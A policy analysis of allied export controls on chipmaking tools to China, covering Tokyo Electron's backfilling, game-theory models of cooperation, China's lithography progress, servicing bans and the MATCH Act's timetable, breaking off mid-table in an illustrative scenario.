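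Tokyo Electron is more likely to have taken over American business, because it competes with the American companies in etching, deposition and cleaning. It sold $1.23 billion to restricted companies in 2024, so it can have taken over at most that much from the American companies that year. How much of this it would have sold anyway is unknown. The committee did not publish sales by type of tool, which would be needed to show that a factory replaced a particular American machine with a Japanese one. Tokyo Electron's share of the world etching market fell in the year to March 2026, according to Envalith. Large-scale backfilling would not lower that share, although a worldwide figure could hide gains at a few Chinese factories.

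Some of the trade stayed with an American seller but moved to different Chinese buyers. Lam's sales to companies that Washington had already listed fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Its sales to companies that Washington listed later rose by $2 billion, and the committee suspects that these companies were replacing the restricted ones as buyers. Washington also let some sales to restricted companies continue. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one unnamed toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. American officials approved 110 and denied 22, and most of the rest were still pending or had been returned without a decision.

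Tokyo Electron has therefore probably backfilled some American sales, but these were worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, or at most a little over a billion, far less than the tripling suggests. The American companies lost more from controls on particular customers than their competitors took from them. Chinese toolmakers may also have gained. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

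### An illustration: two countries with rival tools

A simple model with invented numbers shows why governments that want the same controls may still fail to agree on them. Two countries, A and B, sell rival etching tools to China. If both sell, each earns 10. If one leaves, the other picks up most of its orders and earns 18. Each government values China having no etching tools as much as an income of 15. If only one country leaves, it gets 0, because it loses its sales and China can still buy from the other.

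| | B stops selling | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops selling** | A gets 15, B gets 15 | A gets 0, B gets 18 |
| **A sells** | A gets 18, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

The two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Both are better off if both stop selling, which is worth 15 to each, than if both sell, which is worth 10 to each. But whatever the other decides, each does better by selling. If B stops, A gets 18 by selling and 15 by stopping. If B sells, A gets 10 by selling and 0 by stopping. The same is true for B, so without an agreement both sell.

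A country that breaks a joint agreement gains 3, the difference between 18 and 15. A penalty larger than 3, such as a fine or the loss of some other benefit, would leave neither country with a reason to sell as long as the other holds back.

A penalty of 4 would sustain an existing agreement, but it might not be enough to start one. If a government expects the other to sell, it still gains more by selling, which brings 6 (10 minus the penalty of 4), than by stopping, which brings nothing. Only a penalty above 10 would make stopping the better choice whatever the other country did. With a smaller penalty, each government needs some assurance that its partner will stop too, such as controls that take effect on the same day.

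The two countries may also be able to do without a formal penalty if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each resumes selling for good once it discovers that the other has cheated. A cheat then gains 3 a year while it escapes notice and loses 5 a year afterwards, when both are back at 10 instead of 15. Suppose also that a government gives each year's income 80 percent of the weight of the year before. Cheating for *n* years before discovery then pays only if

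0.8ⁿ < 3 ÷ 8

which is true from the fifth year on. A country that would be caught within four years does better by keeping its word.

Much therefore depends on how soon the partners would notice. They would quickly see a large increase in sales to China, because most big toolmakers publish China's share of their revenue every quarter. But the companies do not report which customer bought which tool, and governments seldom disclose their licensing decisions. A country could approve a few sales to an advanced factory without visibly changing its companies' accounts.

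The dilemma also disappears if the governments place a high enough or low enough value on denial. At a value of 20 instead of 15, a government would stop selling whenever it expected the other to stop, even without a penalty. At 8, both countries would be better off selling, so an agreement to stop would not be worth making. Officials who argue about penalties may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous China's access to the tools is.

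### A different problem: one country with a near-monopoly

Lithography is an exception to this model, because ASML's only foreign rival in immersion machines is Nikon, which is much smaller. The Dutch government therefore gains little from a promise by its allies not to replace the sales ASML gives up. Its problem is that the Netherlands bears almost all the cost of restricting those sales.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country with a monopoly would lose 30 by leaving the Chinese market and values denying China its tools at 15. It would keep selling if it acted alone, because leaving would make it 15 worse off. An ally with no such sales values the same denial at 40. Together they value it at 55, which is more than the loss of 30, so both can gain if the ally covers part of that loss.

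The payment has to be more than 15 for the supplier to gain and less than 40 for the ally to gain. If it is 25, for example, the supplier gets 15 from denial and 25 from its ally but loses 30, so it ends up 10 ahead. The ally gives up 25 for denial worth 40, so it ends up 15 ahead. The payment could take the form of orders, investment or lower tariffs instead of cash.

The ally could also secure the same control with a threat. If it can impose a penalty above 15, the supplier will stop selling to avoid it. But the supplier then ends up 15 worse off than before, while the ally gains the whole 40 without giving anything up. The supplier's government would have a strong reason to look for a way to end the control later.

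The House committee wants toolmakers from all the allied countries to share the short-term pain equally. Identical rules would not achieve this, because a ban on etching tools would hit both American and Japanese companies, while a ban on immersion machines would fall almost entirely on one Dutch company. The committee also suggests lower tariffs and joint investment as incentives for allies, which could serve as the kind of payment described in the model.

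### What the models leave out

Both models assume that the allies can deny China a tool completely. Chinese companies already make some etching and deposition tools, and they would take part of any market that foreign companies left. If this cut the value of joint restraint in the first model from 15 to 9, both countries would prefer to keep selling, which is worth 10 to each, and a penalty that made them stop would leave both worse off. Chinese competition also lowers the 10 they can expect from selling in future years, so its effect on their choice depends on whether the value of restraint or the value of selling falls faster. In immersion lithography, where China has no commercially viable machine of its own, denial is still worth more.

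The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, but the government gets the security benefit of a control while the toolmaker and its shareholders bear most of the cost. The first model's reward of 15 for joint restraint would be 0 for Tokyo Electron, so the company has a reason to oppose an agreement that would benefit Japan as a whole. Lam is already under American controls and cannot easily get them lifted, but it would gain if Japan imposed similar ones on its main competitor. An American toolmaker may therefore favour stricter allied controls even if it dislikes its own.

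Beijing could also influence the choice by promising more orders to whichever country kept selling, since state-owned companies place most of the Chinese orders. This would raise the 18 in the table, so an agreement would need a larger penalty. Beijing could also punish a country that stopped selling, for example by restricting exports of raw materials.

What a toolmaker loses by leaving China, and what its rivals gain, also depends on the market. In 2026 toolmakers have more orders than they can fill, so a company that left could sell part of its output elsewhere, and its rival would have little spare capacity to take over the abandoned orders. Leaving therefore costs a company less in such a year, and breaking an agreement to leave earns less. In a slump like that of 2023, factories stand idle and Chinese orders are worth more to every toolmaker, so an agreement with a penalty just large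 enough to deter cheating in 2026 could fail when the AI boom ends.

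## Do the controls slow China or speed up its own toolmakers?

The Dutch and Japanese governments have little reason to give up sales if Chinese chipmakers can manage without the tools, and even less if a ban creates new competitors for ASML and Tokyo Electron. So far the controls seem to have both slowed China's chipmakers and helped its toolmakers. SMIC remains several years behind TSMC, and many of the advanced chips it makes do not work. But Chinese factories buy a much larger share of their tools from Chinese companies than they did in 2021. The balance between these two effects depends on the type of tool.

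### What Chinese factories make with imported tools

SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022 without EUV machines, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* reports that SMIC has since introduced N+3, a 5-nanometre-class process it uses to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor. TSMC reached the same two generations in 2018 and 2020 and now makes 2-nanometre chips. SMIC still depends on immersion machines and multi-patterning. Bernstein analyst David Dai told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips further with the tools they have.

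Estimates of SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, are low but vary. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a yield as low as 20 percent for the 5-nanometre process. Industry insiders quoted in the Hindustan Times put the yield of advanced chips made on older lithography machines at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent.

Fedasiuk and Torres also report that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's. That figure more plausibly describes the cost of a wafer than the cost of a working chip. If TSMC gets 80 working chips out of 100 and SMIC gets 20, each of SMIC's working chips costs four times as much even when the wafers cost the same. If SMIC's wafers also cost 40 to 50 percent more, each working chip costs almost six times as much, or about three times as much at a yield of 40 percent. SMIC and Huawei have been willing to absorb such costs because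 Huawei cannot order from TSMC.

Huawei reportedly shipped about 800,000 of its Ascend AI accelerators in 2025. Most used chips that TSMC had made and Huawei had stockpiled before American sanctions took effect, so the shipments are little evidence of what SMIC can make. The stockpile is now running out, which makes 2026 a better test of SMIC. Huawei's target for the year is 1.6 million dies, the individual chips cut from a wafer. Each Ascend 910C contains two, so the target would be enough for 800,000 of them, no more than the number of accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025. Fedasiuk and Torres expect Chinese machines to meet the target, but they put China's current output at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry.

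Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips. CXMT is China's main producer of DRAM, and YMTC makes NAND, the memory that stores data in phones and computers. Both rely heavily on ASML's machines, and CSIS expects that an abrupt end to deliveries or servicing would reduce their output. CXMT is still expanding with imported tools. Anhui, its home province, imported $226 million of chipmaking tools in March 2026, more than twice the monthly average of late 2025, according to Bank of America figures in CNA's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*. Lithography machines made up 57 percent of those imports.

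### How many immersion machines does China have?

The most detailed count comes from Nicholas Brown, a former American export-control official, and Saif Khan, a former technology adviser at the White House and the Commerce Department. In a September 2026 report for the Center for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, they estimate that Chinese-owned factories have imported 343 immersion DUV machines from ASML since 2012. About 270 are in the NXT:1980i class, 28 are more advanced and about 45 are older, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*.

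The number of machines in use could be lower, because Brown and Khan did not subtract retired or re-exported machines, or higher, because they left out foreign-owned factories in China. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* cautions that nobody can reconstruct Brown and Khan's yearly figures from ASML's accounts. Their figure of about 90 NXT:1980i machines for 2024 is plausible, since ASML sold 129 immersion machines that year and 70 percent of them went to China.

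The press often cites an estimate of "at least 340 DUV machines," which is probably the same count and so covers only immersion machines. China has many more ASML machines in total. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, 245 of them dry. If China's 64 percent share of dry machines applies to all 245, it received about 157 in that year alone. Dry machines are useful for making ordinary chips but cannot replace immersion machines for advanced ones.

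Brown and Khan also estimate that one NXT:1980i could support production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910C equivalents a year, provided the factory had all the other tools it needed. At that rate, eight machines would be enough for 800,000 accelerators. Even if the estimate is five times too high, Huawei would need only about 40 of the roughly 300 suitable machines. A shortage of lithography machines is therefore unlikely to be limiting Ascend production today. Low yields, memory, packaging and gaps in other equipment are more likely constraints.

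Most of the machines probably make memory or ordinary logic chips, such as 28-nanometre chips. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre supply. Brown and Khan warn that chipmakers could reassign the machines by upgrading a production line, moving a machine to a restricted factory, or sending half-finished wafers from one factory to another. So a ban on new immersion machines would limit the growth of China's memory and 28-nanometre production well before it limited the number of AI chips.

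### How much of their home market do Chinese toolmakers have?

Opponents of wider controls argue that such controls speed up China's switch to its own tools. A chipmaker that can buy the best foreign tool has no reason to risk its wafers on a Chinese one. If it loses access to the foreign tool, it has to try the Chinese one, and the Chinese toolmaker then gets revenue and feedback on what goes wrong in a working factory. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* identifies the lack of such feedback as the main barrier for Chinese tools in advanced production.

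The market figures fit this argument. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers had less than a tenth of their home market in 2021, 16 percent in 2024, 21 percent in 2025 and over a quarter in 2026. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the share at 8 percent in 2021 and 23.2 percent in 2025, and forecasts 39 percent by 2030.

The China Semiconductor Industry Association gives higher figures, with the share of domestically sourced tools rising from 25 to 35 percent in 2025 alone, according to van Gerven's (2026) *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*. Reports disagree about whether this is the share of tools that factories bought that year or of all the tools they use. It is probably the share of purchases, because a whole country's stock of machines would hardly change so much in a year. Tom's Hardware's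 *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* breaks the association's figures down by type of tool.

| Tool | Bernstein, 2025 | Industry association, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 21% | 35% |
| Dry etching | 31% | Over 40% (all etching) |
| Deposition | 27% | Over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | Not given | 25% |
| Lithography | Not given | 18% |

The 18 percent for lithography consists mostly of machines for older chips and for packaging. Sales of China's deposition tools grew 67 percent in 2025 and sales of its dry-etching tools grew 37 percent, according to Bernstein. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, earned about $4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, roughly what KLA earned in China in a year. But in March 2026 the heads of Naura and YMTC and a co-founder of SMIC called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

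### Did the controls cause the rise?

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own tools anyway. John Moolenaar, chair of the House China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that China would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out, according to IO+. The history supports him on Beijing's intentions. SMEE, the state-backed lithography company, dates from 2002. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that Beijing's medium- and long-term science plan, which predates the controls, treated lithography as a strategic technology.

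Beijing's intentions do not explain why Chinese toolmakers gained ground when they did, however. Nearly two decades after SMEE's founding, they still had less than a tenth of the home market, and their share then more than doubled in about five years. The controls are one possible reason. Another is that years of state funding finally produced tools good enough to sell. Beijing also reportedly requires chipmakers that expand to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers. That rule might not exist without the controls, so its effect may be partly due to American policy.

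Evidence from individual factories is mixed. Naura supplies more than 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, according to TrendForce. The American rules of October 2022 let SMIC keep buying general-purpose tools for those lines, so lost access cannot be the main reason for Naura's share. At YMTC, which went on the Entity List in December 2022, the Chinese company Piotech raised its share of one kind of deposition tool from 15 to 30 percent, as one would expect if the controls were driving substitution.

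Better data could separate the effect of the controls from other causes. Researchers would need Chinese toolmakers' share of purchases by year, tool type and factory, starting before 2019, when Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. They could then compare factories that lost access to a tool with similar factories that did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Chinese share of deposition tool purchases rose from 10 to 40 percent at the restricted factories and from 10 to 25 percent at the others. Causes that affected both groups, such as subsidies and better Chinese tools, would then account for 15 points of the 30-point rise at the restricted factories, and the controls would account for the other 15.

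This method would probably understate the effect of the controls, because unrestricted factories may also buy Chinese tools if they fear being restricted next. It would work best for the years before the 50 percent rule, which applies to restricted and unrestricted factories alike. The available data series are too coarse for this method. CSET found that China's share rose by eight percentage points in both polishing and dry etching between 2019 and 2024, but that period begins three years before the main American controls.

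A rough comparison from lithography indicates that denying China a machine creates a market for a Chinese version but doesn't make that version easier to build. Chinese factories could buy most of ASML's immersion machines until 2023, and they showed little interest in Chinese ones. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times that year that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". During the same period, the factories bought more and more Chinese etching and cleaning tools, which suggests that access to ASML's machines held back Chinese competitors. But China has never had access to EUV machines, and it still has none of its own that can make chips.

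### How close is China to its own lithography machines?

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, which combines engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. Aishengna plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML sells about 130 a year. The first machines are due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing.

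The Financial Times compared an earlier Yuliangsheng machine to an ASML model from 2008. Aishengna has not published its machine's speed or how accurately it aligns layers. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told CNA that making such a machine run around the clock for a year is very difficult. Another reason for caution is that SMEE announced an immersion machine in 2023 that no factory is known to have used in production.

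Forecasts of China's toolmaking progress differ by several years. UBS expects China to manufacture immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) forecasts that chipmakers will use Chinese machines for large-scale 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s. Part of the gap arises because this milestone is more demanding than building many machines.

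AI Futures Project reaches its date by assuming that China will need as long as ASML did. The first experimental DUV tool appeared in 1988, and TSMC reached 7-nanometre production 30 years later, in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032, and a similar calculation from SMEE's first DUV tool gives 2038. The forecasters also make an estimate from China's 2025 prototype, which they judge to match what ASML had in 2007. ASML needed eight more years to sell a machine capable of 7-nanometre production, and TSMC began that production three years later, so China would get there between 2033 and 2036.

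Both methods are weak because they rest on one company's history. ASML had to discover what worked, whereas Chinese engineers can study its machines, hire its former staff and avoid approaches that failed. ASML also had no reason to support 7-nanometre production before its customers wanted it, so part of the delay may not have been technical. On the other hand, ASML had excellent suppliers and the world's best chipmakers as partners. The mid-2030s look late for a first production line at SMIC, given Aishengna's reported progress, but reasonable for machines that could replace ASML's.

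A Chinese extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine is much further away. A prototype in Shenzhen produces EUV light but has made no chips. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. Beijing wants chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. UBS expects no viable Chinese alternative within a decade, and AI Futures Project forecasts commercial use in the late 2030s.

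### What would happen if servicing stopped?

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in Chinese factories to calibrate machines, swap parts before they fail and repair faults. Immersion machines also need specialised maintenance about every six months. ASML reports in *Customer support* that it meets more than 99 percent of requests for parts within 24 hours by keeping stocks near its customers.

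If ASML and Tokyo Electron left China, Chinese factories could hire most of their service engineers by offering higher pay for the same work. The companies recruit these engineers in China, directly or through local subcontractors, and they would stay. A few specialised jobs require engineers from the Netherlands or elsewhere, whose knowledge would be harder to replace.

Parts are a bigger problem. The laser that produces the machine's light wears out, and its gases run down. The lasers come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan, so a Dutch ban would work much less well if Gigaphoton could still send them. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a Chinese substitute. Chinese factories already get wafer stages (the platforms that move the wafer under the lens), optical elements and sensors from independent suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China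 is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, and use some of them for upgrades that ASML is not allowed to carry out.

Predictions of what would follow vary widely. Some experts cited in ChinaTalk think the advanced tools would stop working within a year. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* made a similar forecast in 2024, but ASML kept servicing the machines, so nobody could test it. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a Washington advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, refers more cautiously to making Huawei's fleet obsolete "within a few years". ChinaTalk's own view is that factories would not suddenly halt, although it is unclear what they would do once the lithography machines failed.

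The closest precedent is the set of American rules that, since October 2022, have barred Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing tools in China's advanced factories without a licence. SMIC has moved from 7-nanometre to 5-nanometre-class chips since then, so someone must have kept its etching, deposition and inspection tools running. The precedent is less clear because US officials licensed some supplies to SMIC. It is also a weaker guide to lithography, where fewer companies can make the parts.

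Machines would probably fail one by one. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of China's working immersion machines, which now number 343, broke down each year for lack of a part. About 200 would still work after five years. If 30 percent failed each year, 58 would be left, more than the 40 that Huawei might need on the cautious estimate above. Beijing could reserve the remaining machines for AI chips and let production of memory and ordinary chips shrink. Factories could also strip broken machines for parts, which would slow the decline.

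But a machine can become useless for advanced chips long before it breaks down. If poor calibration makes its alignment slightly worse, it can still print 28-nanometre chips, but multi-patterning yields fall further. SMIC would be affected first because its yields are already low. A ban on servicing would therefore probably make advanced chips scarcer and more expensive within a year or two, but would be much less likely to stop their production completely.

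#### Could a servicing ban backfire?

A pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the field believes that the ban would give China the technology it lacks. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026) argues that ASML's departure would leave some 350 machines for Aishengna to service, take apart and copy. Aishengna would also gain the data that the machines generate while running, which the engineer considers more valuable. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, and even the factories cannot see it today. @lithos_graphein also argues that selling China some immersion machines keeps Chinese competitors out of the market, citing Nikon, which cannot get its machines into advanced factories even though the engineer considers them as good as ASML's.

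The comparison with Nikon supports continued sales only as long as Chinese factories are free to choose their machines. Beijing can make them use Chinese ones, as it has begun to do with other tools. The argument about copying is also uncertain. Chinese owners can already take their machines apart, and a team of about 100 recent graduates reportedly does this for the EUV project. *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that such work teaches engineers about components but cannot give them the experience needed to make a whole system perform. The paper is about EUV, but its argument may also apply to immersion machines, which ASML also spent many years refining.

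Some of that experience belongs to ASML's Chinese service engineers, which complicates the case for a servicing ban. They now work under ASML's confidentiality rules, but after a ban many would probably work for Aishengna or its customers. Triolo expects this kind of withdrawal to give China's immersion programme "a huge shot in the arm", mainly because factories would have to adopt Chinese machines sooner. A ban would therefore cause disruption now, though how much is uncertain, and give up years of future leverage.

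### How long might the leverage last?

The table gives rough estimates for each type of tool, assuming that China's progress continues at about its recent pace.

| Tool | China's position in 2026 | Remaining leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing tools for older chips | Chinese tools in regular production | Little |
| Etching and deposition tools for advanced chips | Near the required standard, but in short supply | Until about 2030 |
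| Inspection and measurement tools | About a quarter of purchases, by the industry association's count | Probably into the early 2030s |
| New immersion DUV machines | About five machines, still to be tested | Until 2028–2031 (UBS) or the mid-2030s (AI Futures Project) |
| Servicing of immersion machines | Local engineers, but uncertain parts | One to a few years once a ban begins |
| EUV machines | A prototype that has made no chips | Until the late 2030s |

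The estimate for advanced etching and deposition tools is the least certain. ChinaTalk considers Chinese tools good enough, or nearly so, but doubts that China could quickly build enough of them to replace Tokyo Electron's. Yole Group's forecast implies that foreign companies will still supply about three-fifths of all tools in 2030, so losing foreign tools would hurt China even then.

The supplier countries are therefore losing leverage fastest in etching and deposition, where they most need one another's cooperation. The United States and Japan would have to act together, and an agreement that takes several years to negotiate might come too late to matter. The Dutch government can act alone on EUV, where it also has the most time.

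Japan could keep its influence even if it loses its lead in etching. Aishengna imports many critical components from Japan, so a Japanese control on parts could delay the Chinese immersion machine. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive resists for the main types of DUV lithography, according to AI Futures Project. For now, a factory with a Chinese lithography machine would still have to import its resist.

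## Can the United States impose its controls on foreign toolmakers?

The United States can claim control over many Dutch and Japanese tools without the consent of either government. Its export law covers foreign machines that contain enough American parts or depend on American technology, which could include nearly every advanced chipmaking tool. So far the Commerce Department has mostly not applied this law to tools from the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would force it to apply the law to any ally whose controls are weaker than the American ones. As of 5 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed it.

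### American parts in a foreign machine

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product comes under American export law if controlled American parts and software make up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. Only parts that would need an American licence for that destination count. If a Dutch machine sold for $60 million and contained $9 million of such parts, the American share would be 15 percent, so ASML could ship it to China without an American licence. If the threshold were 10 percent, ASML would need one.

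This rule explains why the first Trump administration had to persuade the Dutch government to stop an EUV sale. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in a conservative newsletter, the machine fell below the threshold, so Washington could not block the sale on its own. Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, took the matter to the Dutch prime minister.

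The Commerce Department can lower the threshold for American content by regulation. In October 2023 it set the threshold at zero for immersion machines of the NXT:1980i class going to advanced Chinese factories, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under American controls. The rule exempted machines from a country that had put them on its own control list, so the Dutch government took over licensing when it listed them in September 2024. The MATCH Act would use the same method on a much larger scale.

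### American technology behind a foreign product

The foreign direct product rule can cover a product that has no American parts. It applies when the product comes directly from American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment comes directly from American technology or software.

The Trump administration used the rule against Huawei in 2020. Huawei designed its own chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan with American deposition, etching and inspection tools. TSMC therefore needed an American licence to deliver them, and it stopped taking Huawei's orders.

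In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to chipmaking tools. The extension covers certain advanced tools going anywhere in China and a wider range of tools going to particular Chinese companies on the Entity List. A foreign tool can be covered if it contains a chip made with American technology in both cases. Most chipmakers use American tools, so almost any machine with modern electronics could meet that condition.

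The department exempted tools shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A South Korean company may therefore need an American licence to export a kind of deposition tool that Tokyo Electron can ship from Japan with only a Japanese licence. The exemption rewarded allies for having controls but did not oblige them to refuse any particular customer. The department could bring Dutch and Japanese tools under the rule by removing the two countries from the list of exempt countries.

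### Control through essential parts

Washington can also keep a foreign machine out of China by withholding an essential part. ASML, for example, gets light sources from its American subsidiary, Cymer. The Commerce Department could let Cymer ship them to the Netherlands on condition that ASML did not put them in machines for China. The department would then be controlling an export from the United States, which is legally simpler than claiming authority over a whole Dutch machine.

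The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the MATCH Act text prepared for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, lists parts for officials to consider, including deep-ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers, radio-frequency power generators and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place with an electric charge. The generators and chucks matter for etching and deposition, so pressure through these parts could reach Tokyo Electron as well as ASML.

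How well US controls on foreign toolmakers work depends on whether the toolmakers can get parts from another country. Japan's Gigaphoton could supply light sources in place of Cymer unless the Japanese government stopped it, and the optics come from Zeiss in Germany.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Under both the House and Senate versions, American officials list the tools and Chinese factories to control, negotiate with allies, and report to Congress. If an ally has not adopted controls with the "same practical effect" by a deadline, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to tools from that country. The two versions set different deadlines, which is why press reports contradict each other.

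The Senate bill, S. 4281, dates from 13 April 2026. The House committee approved its own version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative group that supports the bill. In June the House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, submitted a slightly different text for the defence bill, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The table counts days from the date the law takes effect.

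| | House committee, April | Amendment for the House defence bill, June | Senate bill, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of tools and factories | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 |
| Account of diplomacy to Congress | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| Decision on each ally | Day 240 | Day 240 | Day 150 |
| Longest extension | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Latest possible decision | Day 300 | Day 300 | Day 240 |
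| Applications to service tools | Licence needed, standard unclear | Licence needed, standard unclear | Licence needed, policy of denial |

In April, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported a 150-day deadline, which the House committee later changed. In December, Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reported that allies would have eight months, which fits the House's 240 days. The Senate bill would also allow 240 days with its full extension.

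The Senate bill is faster than the House texts, but its conditions for applying American controls to an ally are harder to meet. Officials must first certify that they have exhausted diplomacy, that it has failed, and that more delay would materially undermine national security. Under the House texts, American controls follow unless officials certify that every allied supplier country has complied. Neither chamber's text sets a separate deadline for the Commerce Department to issue the rules for allies, so an unwilling department could still delay after the decision.

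#### Which tools and factories

The House committee's text covers tools and components that no "country of concern" makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The text also sets a minimum list, based on the American control list of 1 January 2026 but without the overlay test for one class of lithography machine. Removing that test in effect covers every immersion DUV machine, including older ones that need no Dutch licence today.

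Dry lithography machines are not on the minimum list because they cannot print fine enough features. Officials could still add them, because no Chinese machine is known to match ASML's in high-volume production. The decision would matter a great deal to ASML, which sells many dry machines in China.

The minimum list stays the same even if Chinese companies catch up, because the test of market leadership applies only to tools that officials add. If Aishengna were making good immersion machines by 2030, the House committee's text would still control ASML's machines until the law expired, five years after it took effect.

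Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool has comparable capabilities only if advanced chipmakers outside countries of concern would choose it over the market leader's tool or have no preference between the two. A tool can therefore be good enough for SMIC without counting as a substitute.

An ally has to control exports to certain factories as well as exports of certain tools. The House committee's text covers any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, the restricted facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese toolmakers. The sponsors' original list of chipmakers also included Huawei and Hua Hong, according to a release by Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), who leads the effort in the Senate. The text exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China as long as they stay foreign-owned, but it doesn't exempt new ones.

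#### Any American content

Both texts lower the de minimis threshold to zero for sales to the listed factories. The House committee's version still counts only controlled American content, while the Senate's counts any American content. This difference may matter little in practice, because both texts also cover any foreign item containing a chip, wherever it was made, that is presumed to depend on American technology.

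The definition of an ally is also broad, covering any country that makes one of the controlled tools or components and is not a country of concern. Germany could qualify because of Zeiss's optics, and South Korea because of its deposition tools. Even if the Netherlands and Japan comply by the House deadline, another supplier country could therefore still be listed as noncompliant.

### Has Congress passed it?

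Congress has passed a defence bill, which sets policy for the US armed forces, every year for more than half a century, so legislators often use it to pass measures that might otherwise stall. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report from 15 July that Senator Jim Banks reposted, said that senators planned to include the MATCH Act in a package of amendments to their version. House Republicans (2026) announced on 23 July that the House had passed its own defence bill.

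Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed to include the MATCH Act, as Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day. It stayed in at the stage when the White House usually asks for changes. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a different chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence package.

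By 5 December Congress had not published the final text, and neither chamber had passed it. Members were still arguing over other parts of the package. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that 12 senators wanted leaders to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel.

It is also unclear which deadline the negotiators chose. According to Amuse on X, the Senate's amendment to the defence bill gave officials 150 days, extendable by up to 90. The eight months reported in December match the House committee's version.

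Under an important change Eastland described, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools, but the law would not ban them from doing so. This is close to what the House committee proposed in April, so it looks like a retreat from the Senate's policy of denial. The Dutch government has already rejected the change as insufficient.

Being allowed to apply for a licence helps little if officials refuse most applications. The House committee's text applies a presumption of denial to exports but not directly to servicing. However, it also requires officials to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which suggests the presumption applies to servicing too. Unless the final text clarifies this, the Commerce Department could read the law either way.

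### One scanner under the timetable

Suppose SMIC owns an NXT:1980i, which ASML maintains under a yearly contract, and has ordered a second one. Suppose also that the House committee's version becomes law on 21 December 2026, a date chosen only for illustration.

| Date | Step in the law | Effect on ASML and SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2026 | Negotiations begin | ASML still needs only Dutch licences; SMIC has a reason to hurry its order |
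| 21 March 2027 | Officials complete the review | The scanner and SMIC's factory are covered, because the law already names them by reference |
| 20 April 2027 | Report on diplomacy | ASML learns little for certain, since officials can still negotiate |
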